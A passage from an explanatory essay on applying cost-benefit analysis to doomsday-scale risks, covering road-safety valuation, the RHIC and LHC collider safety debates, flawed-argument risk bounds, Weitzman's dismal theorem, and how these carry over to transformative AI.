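# Advanced AI and the economics of doomsday-scale risk

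## Cost-benefit analysis and what is said to be different about doomsday

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to choose between courses of action by adding up their gains and losses in one unit, usually money, with each weighted by its probability. Governments use it to judge roads, medicines, pollution limits and safety rules. Over the past two decades, a small group of economists, lawyers and philosophers has also applied it to events that could kill everyone. Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, count Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, among the first to propose this. They trace the more formal estimates to a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on asteroid impacts. Later work covered climate change, and in the last decade attention has moved to artificial intelligence.

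An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss so severe that humanity never recovers. Economists disagree about whether cost-benefit analysis can be applied to one. Some argue that extinction violates the method's assumptions and that advanced AI adds a separate difficulty. Others, including Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the method works as it stands and that governments have failed to use it.

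### A road-safety rule

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, required new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian and brakes if the driver does not. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million, mostly for software. That is around $23 per vehicle, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditing office.

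To compare dollars with deaths, economists put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. They base it on willingness to pay, the most that people would pay to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. They ask people directly, or they look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,160 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent, on average, one death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and it is the figure NHTSA used, in 2020 dollars. (The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025.) At $11.6 million each, the 362 lives are worth about $4.2 billion, not counting the injuries.

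The benefits arrive over the years a car is on the road, so NHTSA discounted them, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The benefits exceed the costs by $7.26 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and by $5.82 billion at 7 per cent, so the rule passes easily at either rate. Over longer periods, the choice of rate can determine whether benefits exceed costs. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3 per cent and about $1,150 at 7 per cent. Officials have not settled on a rate even for ordinary rules. *Circular A-4* (2025) describes a 2023 revision of the federal guidance that lowered the central rate to 2 per cent. The White House budget office rescinded that revision in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

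Behind the dollars stands a theory of expected utility. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so economists convert consumption $c$ into utility $u(c)$ before averaging over possible outcomes. A common choice is

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ, the utility curvature, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer (at γ = 1 the function becomes the logarithm). Take a person with an even chance of living on $50,000 or $150,000 a year. With γ = 0 the gamble is as good as a certain $100,000; with γ = 1 it is as good as about $86,600, and with γ = 2 only $75,000. For a $23 charge on a new car the curve is practically straight, so NHTSA could add up dollars and forget about utility.

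That convenience depends on the change being marginal, small enough to leave prices, incomes and the value of other projects as they were. The braking rule also meets two conditions that analysts rarely state. First, its probabilities come from counting crashes. American police reported nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. Second, the regulator can recover from a mistake. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, as CollisionWeek reported in *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Whichever side is right, NHTSA will have more crash data and another chance to change the rule.

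### A formula in which the future can end

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, devoted a lecture to the economics of human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He took the standard expression for social welfare and included a term for survival:

$$W=\mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

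Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, ρ is the discount rate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures. The survival term $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that utility is a steady 1 unit a year and ρ is 2 per cent. The whole future is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 units. A recession that cuts utility by a tenth for three years, after which everything continues as before, acts through $c_t$ and reduces the total by about 0.29 units. Extinction today acts through $S_t$ and removes all 50. A risk of extinction also lowers the total. If the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is a constant δ, welfare becomes 1/(ρ + δ). A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent reduces the 50 units to about 47.6, a loss as large as about eight such recessions. Leigh concludes that extinction differs from a recession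 "in structure, not only in scale".

In most of economics, adding a constant to everybody's utility changes no decisions, but in this formula it matters because $S_t$ sets the utility of extinction at exactly zero. With γ = 2, the utility function above is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction would count as an improvement. Modellers therefore add a constant large enough to give life a positive value. They can estimate its size from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people would give up for a better chance of staying alive.

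Discounting can also make extinction look trivial. With ρ raised to 5 per cent, a certain extinction one hundred years from now counts as a loss of about 0.13 units, less than half the loss from a three-year recession today. Leigh finds such rates hard to defend when they are applied to lives rather than income. He points out that at 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus alone would outweigh all eight billion people now living. Tseng, Chen and Hwang use a rate of zero in their main calculation because, they argue, rates of 3 to 8 per cent far exceed any plausible yearly chance of catastrophe and so hide its effect. If ρ is zero and there is no end date, only the hazard rate keeps the value of the future finite.

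The integral also leaves open whose utility it counts. Leigh takes the main alternatives from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but those who would have been born later lose nothing, since they never come to exist. On the total view, the sum of wellbeing matters, so extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. The difference is enormous, since one estimate Leigh cites allows for a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. He doubts that such lives could have no value at all. Shulman and Thornley raise the opposite problem, that a government that fully applied the total view would have to impose extreme costs on living citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and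 voters would remove it from office.

### Claims about what sets extinction apart

Doomsday allows no second try, whereas most economic mistakes, Leigh observes, are recoverable. A parliament can repeal a bad policy, and a country can rebuild after a war. The survival term already accounts for the size of the loss, but not for the lack of feedback like that which allowed NHTSA to test cars and then revisit its own deadline. Leigh infers that uncertainty about a terminal risk is a reason to do more about it. This inference is weaker when caution itself does irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a cure that the delayed technology would have brought.

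Extinction also has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. Fire brigades and insurers can plan around the yearly chance of a house fire, which is about 1 in 300. For human extinction, analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement, and for AI mainly on judgement. Leigh connects this to Knightian uncertainty, in which no well-founded probabilities can be given. He still does not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis, because they would lose a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss. *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* is more critical of the method. It argues that, for disasters that are large, irreversible and uncertain, a single figure for net benefit hides choices between values that politicians ought to make openly.

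Another difficulty is that the value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny risks, and scaling it up to large ones soon gives absurd results. At $11.6 million per life, removing a 10 per cent chance of death would be worth $1.16 million to each person, which is more than most people have. Scaling up can overstate what people would pay to escape a large risk, because their budgets limit them, and understate what they would need to be paid to accept it, since perhaps no sum would be enough. Jonathan Colmer raised a related doubt about COVID-19. He thought existing estimates of the benefit of pandemic measures were probably too low, but he could not tell by how much, and he questioned how helpful the conventional approach was in that kind of crisis. Each potential global catastrophe also affects which other risks are worth taking, according to the American Economic Association's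 summary of work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, which describes it as a background risk.

The last general claim is that markets provide too little protection against extinction. A traditional moral defence of cost-benefit analysis is that if a project's gains exceed its losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. After an extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, and no insurer or court is left to arrange it. Prices set beforehand do not solve this problem, because future people cannot bid for their own survival, and a country that pays for safety shares the benefit with every other country, so each has reason to let the others pay. In Leigh's notation, the marginal social benefit of mitigation exceeds the marginal private benefit.

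All of this applies to asteroids as much as to AI. AI is said to differ because its gains and its danger come from the same source. An asteroid has no benefits. Defending against one costs money and improves the odds on $S_t$, and the threat is comparatively well measured, at roughly one chance in a hundred million per year in the figures that Tseng, Chen and Hwang collect. A particle collider produces knowledge, little of which reaches a market. Transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most or all economically valuable work and so change the rate of growth itself, could raise $c_t$ enormously, but the same capability is what people fear. Leigh compares it to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time and has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

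If the gains from AI and the risk of extinction rise together, averaging them separately overstates the expected benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to prove weak or powerful. Weak AI leaves utility at 1 and carries no extinction risk. Powerful AI doubles utility for survivors but carries a 40 per cent chance of extinction. An analyst who averages the gains (1.5) and the survival odds (80 per cent) separately and then multiplies them gets 1.2. Calculating expected utility in each case and then averaging gives 1.1, half the improvement over 1, because utility doubles only in the case that carries the risk. Some of the correlation might run the other way, since a more capable society also has better tools for protecting itself, but this is an empirical question on which nobody has data yet.

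### The case for the ordinary method

Shulman and Thornley answer with a standard cost-benefit calculation of the kind transport ministries use. They propose a ten-year package for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety, and they estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Because such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range at the time, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. It falls to $646 billion if all of it is treated as coming at the end of the decade and discounted at 7 per cent.

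Every assumption in that calculation makes the conclusion harder to reach, except the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds consistent with present evidence and consider whether the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The figure need not be exact, because the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points on their most cautious assumptions, and at about 0.025 points with the department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate.

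The calculation also addresses most of the claims about extinction. Deaths on the road are irreversible too, and people price the risk of them every day. Where there are no frequencies, analysts can use near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and technological trends, though Shulman and Thornley concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen often enough to justify the pandemic part of the package by themselves. The catastrophe is vast, but the change in each American's risk of dying is about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, and the value of a statistical life was designed for changes of that kind. About 80 per cent of the American life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test on a person-affecting view. The analysis can also include what living citizens are willing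 to pay to protect later generations. $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges from which survivors could restart civilisation.

There is also a political argument for using standard cost-benefit analysis. Executive orders have required American agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. A government that extended the practice to catastrophes would not be adopting a new philosophy, and it would rarely ask citizens to pay much more than their own interests warrant. On this view, the existing method is adequate for AI, but it needs better estimates of the risk and of what safety work achieves.

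This is a strong argument for spending more on safety, and it holds even if the claims about extinction are all true. It is less useful for deciding whether to build the technology. Shulman and Thornley price a modest purchase of safety with everything else held constant, whereas a decision about transformative AI could greatly change both consumption and survival at once. Defenders of the ordinary method can reply that the value of a statistical life also fixes the constant in the utility function, and that this constant and γ are enough to value large changes. The economist Charles Jones takes this approach in his model of AI and growth. The result then depends heavily on γ at income levels where nobody has yet observed a choice.

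## Particle colliders: weighing an experiment that might destroy the Earth

Deciding whether to build something that might kill everyone is simplest when it has little effect on the rest of the economy. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The main benefit would be knowledge about matter in the early universe, and the risk was a small and disputed chance that the collisions would destroy the planet.

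The dispute began on the letters page of *Scientific American*, where the physicist Frank Wilczek answered a worry that RHIC might create black holes. He did not think this was credible, but according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added, apparently as an afterthought, that the machine might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new and stable form of matter. The press took up the story even though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Brookhaven's director commissioned a safety review from Wilczek and three colleagues, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote another.

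### What would have to go wrong

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have suggested that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. If a collision made a small, negatively charged lump of strange matter that came to rest in the laboratory wall, the lump would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again. This process would repeat without limit. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), the CERN paper, describes the Earth ending up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

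*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned from Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that must all hold for a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, to destroy the Earth. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision of heavy nuclei must be able to make such a lump, and the stable form must have a negative charge. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely to hold. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model that they thought likely to overestimate the danger predicted one negatively charged strangelet of a typical size in $10^{46}$ collisions. RHIC would produce about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in ten years.

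That is a theoretical argument about a substance nobody has seen, so both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, strike other matter throughout the universe at energies as high as a collider's. If such collisions were dangerous, their effects should be visible. This argument is strongest against another feared disaster, in which a violent collision shifts empty space into a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Jaffe and colleagues divided the number of RHIC collisions by that figure and got an upper bound of $2\times10^{-36}$ on the probability that RHIC would cause this disaster. When they counted only nuclei as heavy as gold, the bound was $2\times10^{-26}$.

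For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface. Cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron about $10^{28}$ times in five billion years. Because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, any strangelet it makes flies off at high speed and will probably break up before it stops, whereas two collider beams meeting head-on can leave one nearly at rest. They therefore discounted the lunar collisions by a factor of a million, which left $10^{22}$. Since the Moon survives, they put the chance per collision below one in $10^{22}$. Multiplied by RHIC's $2\times10^{11}$ collisions, this gives at most 1 in 50 billion over the machine's ten-year life.

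This bound assumes that iron works as well as gold for making strangelets and that energies well below RHIC's are enough. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the bound weakens to 1 in 100,000. If the collisions must also involve nuclei as heavy as gold, there is no bound.

Dar and colleagues assumed a worse case, in which strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, so that none would survive on the Moon. They therefore considered open space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on, as they would in a collider. The resulting strangelets would drift in the interstellar gas until a forming star swept them up, and would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers could not have missed a new kind that raised the total by half. This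 limits the risk from ten years of running RHIC to no more than 1 in 50 million. But the limit holds only if strangelets last for the millions of years before a star forms. One that decayed after a second would vanish harmlessly in space, but at RHIC, on Long Island, it would still have ample time to stop and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this objection. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, though none affected the theoretical case.

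### The Large Hadron Collider

The supernova argument is weaker for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose heavy-ion beams were to have about thirty times the energy of RHIC's. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, because cosmic rays are scarcer at higher energies. That would raise the limit on the risk from 1 in 50 million to roughly 1 in 1,000. They advised finding better limits before the machine ran.

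By then black holes had returned as the main worry. Wilczek had ruled them out using theoretical assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to create microscopic black holes.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by CERN's own reviewers (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimates that cosmic-ray collisions have already amounted to about 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth and $10^{31}$ in the visible universe. Because the products of those collisions move faster than the LHC's would, the reviewers added fallback arguments. Microscopic black holes should evaporate through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has directly detected. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric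 charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could grow quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, and slower-growing ones would need billions of years to harm the Earth.

For strangelets, the reviewers could use measurements from RHIC, which fitted the picture of collisions as a furnace and implied that the LHC, being hotter, was even less likely to make strangelets. They concluded that there was no conceivable danger but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford.

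### Posner's calculation

None of these physicists weighed the danger against the value of the experiment. Richard Posner did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive. A hostile review from the Mises Institute cited the $600 trillion figure as an example of the whole method's absurdity. The value of a statistical life for American workers was about $7 million at the time. Multiplying that by the world's population would give $42 quadrillion, but Posner did not simply do this, as The Harvard Crimson explained in an article on the book.

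For the probability he took 1 in 10 million, which The Harvard Crimson treats as the chance over a decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Loss if the disaster happens: $600 trillion.
- Chance of it over ten years: 1 in 10 million.
- Expected cost: $60 million, or $6 million a year.
- Expected deaths: 600, or 60 a year.

RHIC's benefit is a decade of discoveries in basic physics, which have no market price. On these figures, RHIC is worth running if the discoveries are worth at least $60 million more than the machine costs to build and operate.

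The expected cost is the probability of disaster multiplied by the value of what would be lost, and neither is known to within a factor of ten. The expected cost would be $6 billion if the probability were 1 in 100,000, $600 million at 1 in a million, $6 million at 1 in 100 million, and $12,000 if the collider's true risk equalled the strictest of the lunar bounds. Treating the original odds as yearly would multiply the expected cost by about ten, and using the American value of a life would multiply it by seventy.

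A Harvard physicist objected that the Moon's survival had already shown the experiment to be safe. As The Harvard Crimson's *Safe at Any Speed* acknowledged, Posner had anticipated this objection by pointing to the difference between fixed targets and head-on collisions. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) was persuaded that the risks Posner described deserved more attention, but thought that Posner had developed his cost-benefit framework thinly, applied it unevenly and relied on separate arguments for each risk. In the collider case, the framework does at least show how large the benefit would have to be at any given probability, although it cannot be used to determine that probability.

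### How small a risk is small enough

In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues gave bounds ten times weaker than those above, as high as 1 in 10,000 under some assumptions. They wrote that even these bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bounds by the number of people who would die.

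| Evidence | What the bound assumes | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron and lower energies are enough | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Needs very heavy nuclei; lower energies are enough | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron is enough; needs RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
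| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | Strangelets last until stars form | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Kent stressed that these are upper bounds and that the real risk may be zero. But he argued that a bound is sufficient reassurance by itself only if one would go ahead with the risk that high. He did not believe any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and anyone averse to risk should regard a gamble with the same expected number of deaths as at least as bad.

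Kent also found that the physicists had misinterpreted their own results. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound of 1 in 500 million per year allows a chance of about 63 per cent that the Earth is destroyed over that period. In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how Jaffe and colleagues might have gone wrong. On their original, most cautious figures, if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have encountered about 10,000 of them and survived with probability $e^{-10{,}000}$, effectively zero. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, however, the Moon would have encountered one on average and survived with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

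Kent took a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not tolerate a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applied to six billion deaths, the same standard allows a risk of about $10^{-15}$ a year, and counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to $10^{-22}$. Scientists had accepted a far higher risk in wartime. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up.

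Jaffe and colleagues responded by revising their review. They removed the reassuring remarks, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and based their argument on theory. They also noted that finding a loophole in a bound does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, though he complained that in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version. Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN paper, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

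On that point Kent has the better argument, because every road-safety analysis uses the same multiplication. His limit of $10^{-15}$ is easier to dispute, since it leaves out the benefits. Kent conceded that basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", which would permit any artificial risk of extinction below the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He objected that the presence of a natural danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

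### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

If the case for safety rests on theory, its strength depends on how far one can trust the theorists' reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. Call the report's figure $p$, the chance that its argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed $q$. The overall risk is then

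$$(1-f)\,p+f\,q.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 10 million to the risk, so the total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged.

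Evidence collected by Ord and colleagues suggests that serious flaws are more common than 1 in 10,000. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny given to the best. The supernova argument has about thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. Experts who knew the stakes were high predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

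The RHIC case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if colliding nuclei often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, five years after RHIC started running, and found a reassuringly low risk of less than one in $10^{12}$ per year.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought nobody had shown. The risk of disaster given a flaw is the most doubtful number in the calculation. An error in an argument about white dwarfs would not by itself make black holes dangerous, because several other pieces of physics would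 also have to be wrong. If that risk is one in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, the total in the example above is about 1 in 900 million, close to the report's own figure. The formula shows that nobody should read $10^{-40}$ as a literal probability, but it does not show that the LHC was dangerous.

It might also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all possible error that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They add that independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, and they praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for offering three such arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. The arguments do have to be independent, however, and Kent had warned that the evidence from nature relies on some of the same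 theory it is supposed to support.

### What carries over to AI

Kent's calculation of expected deaths applies unchanged to AI, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths whatever the cause. The same is true of his advice that society should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

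The formula for flawed arguments has less effect when the estimated risk is already high. Ord and colleagues note that it may only raise a risk of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. It would matter far more if a developer claimed to have shown that a powerful AI system was almost certainly harmless. Collider physicists can reply that a disaster would still require several well-tested theories to fail, but that reply would be much weaker for AI, because no settled theory predicts how such a system will behave. Physicists can also point to cosmic-ray collisions on billions of other planets. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record, so estimates of its risk rely on surveys of experts.

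Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against the smaller and more frequent accidents that it predicts. This is easier for AI than for colliders, because AI systems fail in small ways that people can record and count, whereas a strangelet disaster has no minor version. It is unclear how much people can learn from those failures about a much more capable system.

Colliders and AI differ most in their benefits. Cancelling RHIC would have deprived physicists of some discoveries, and even in that case Kent admitted that a risk limit of $10^{-15}$ might be too strict once the benefits of research were counted. The benefits of AI could be far larger, so a risk limit set without considering them could not settle whether to build it.

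## Extreme climate change: when the expected loss has no finite value

Posner's collider calculation multiplied an uncertain probability by a fixed loss of $600 trillion, so a small enough probability always made the expected cost small. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this reasoning can fail for climate change. He proved, in what he called the dismal theorem, that when people must learn from limited data how bad the future could get, the expected value of protecting it can grow without limit, however unlikely the worst outcomes are.

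Weitzman started from 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On average, they gave a 5 per cent chance of warming above 7°C. After allowing for the methane and carbon dioxide that thawing soils might release, he guessed that a doubling would bring a 5 per cent chance of warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude" and used the theorem to explain why nobody could do much better.

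### How limited data leads to an infinite value

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Set present consumption at 1 and let $C$ be future consumption after all climate damage. With the utility function from the first section, an extra unit is worth $C^{-\gamma}$ to people who already have $C$. At γ = 2 it is worth 1 at today's level, 4 if consumption has halved and 100 if it has fallen by nine-tenths. The theorem concerns the average of this value over all possible futures,

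$$\mathbb{E}\left[C^{-\gamma}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\gamma Y}\right],\qquad Y=\ln C.$$

Leaving discounting aside, this is the rate at which people today should be willing to give up consumption for a first small amount of guaranteed future consumption.

Suppose first that $Y$ follows a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation $s$ that everyone knows. The average is then

$$\exp\left(-\gamma\mu+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2s^2\right),$$

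which is finite for every $s$, though it rises quickly. With γ = 2 and μ = 0, it is 1.6 at $s$ = 0.5, 7.4 at $s$ = 1 and about 3,000 at $s$ = 2.

In reality nobody knows $s$, so people have to infer it from $n$ observations, each of which might stand for the result of a scientific study. They begin with a prior weight of $s^{-k}$ on each possible value, where a larger $k$ means a stronger initial belief that $s$ is small. However many observations they collect, some probability remains that $s$ is large and the observations happened to vary little. To predict $Y$, they average the bell curves for all possible values of $s$, weighting each by its probability given the data. The result is a Student-t distribution. Its density at a large fall of size $y$ in the logarithm of consumption shrinks only in proportion to $y^{-(n+k)}$.

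Weitzman calls a tail fat if it shrinks more slowly than an exponential, as this one does. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that under a bell curve, an outcome lies more than three standard deviations above the mean only 0.13 per cent of the time. Fat tails make such outcomes more common, and the gap widens for more extreme outcomes.

A fall of size $y$ contributes its density multiplied by the value of an extra unit in that state, or roughly

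$$y^{-(n+k)}\times e^{\gamma y}.$$

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the contributions grow and their total is infinite. More data raises $n$ and moves the turning point further out, but no finite amount removes it. Uncertainty about $s$ produces the fat tail even without a bell curve, and even if the possible outcomes have a hard limit for any given $s$. The result holds for any γ above zero. When γ is above 1, total utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

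The turning point comes at a fall in log consumption of about $(n+k)/\gamma$. With γ = 2 and $n+k$ = 10, consumption at that point is below 1 per cent of today's level. With $n+k$ = 30, it is about a three-millionth, which is too low for anyone to survive. The infinite expected loss therefore comes from futures that the utility function was not meant to describe.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not think that society should pay an infinite price. He set a floor $D$ on consumption, below which people die, and linked it to a number λ that works like a value of a statistical life. For an individual, Weitzman put λ at around 100 times yearly consumption per head. The floor is then

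$$D=\left[1+(\gamma-1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

At γ = 2 this gives a floor of about 1 per cent of today's consumption when λ is 100, and 0.1 per cent when λ is 1,000. But the model requires a value for civilisation, or for life on Earth, and Weitzman could say only that it is presumably much higher than 100.

Assume a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, with γ = 2 and consumption otherwise staying at today's level. If ruin leaves 1 per cent of today's consumption, an extra unit is then worth $0.01^{-2}$ = 10,000 times as much as it is today. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, this adds 10 to the average value of an extra unit, which would otherwise be about 1.

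| Consumption after ruin | Implied λ | Added to expected marginal utility | Share of consumption people would give up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100,000 | 91% |

Lowering the floor a hundredfold multiplies the value of future consumption in the ruined state by 10,000. Moving the discount rate from 1 to 3 per cent changes the present value of a benefit two centuries away by a factor of only about fifty. This is why Weitzman thought that economists who argued over discount rates were missing the larger problem. In his example, people would give up 83 per cent of consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe if λ is 1,000. With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33 per cent.

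The table keeps the chance of ruin fixed, but in the full model consumption is also less likely to fall to a lower floor. If a bell curve gives a 0.1 per cent chance of falling to 1 per cent of today's consumption, the chance of falling to 0.01 per cent is about 1 in 3 billion. The contribution from ruin then drops from 10 to 0.03, and the analyst can safely ignore anything worse. With a fat tail and $n+k$ = 10, the probability falls by a factor of only about 500, so the contribution rises from 10 to about 200. The analyst then can't safely ignore worse outcomes, however low the floor, and the answer depends on a floor that nobody knows how to set.

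### Nordhaus on the conditions

The climate economist William Nordhaus was the theorem's most prominent critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that it holds only under limited conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and the tail of the probability distribution must be fat enough for those near-zero levels to make the expected loss infinite.

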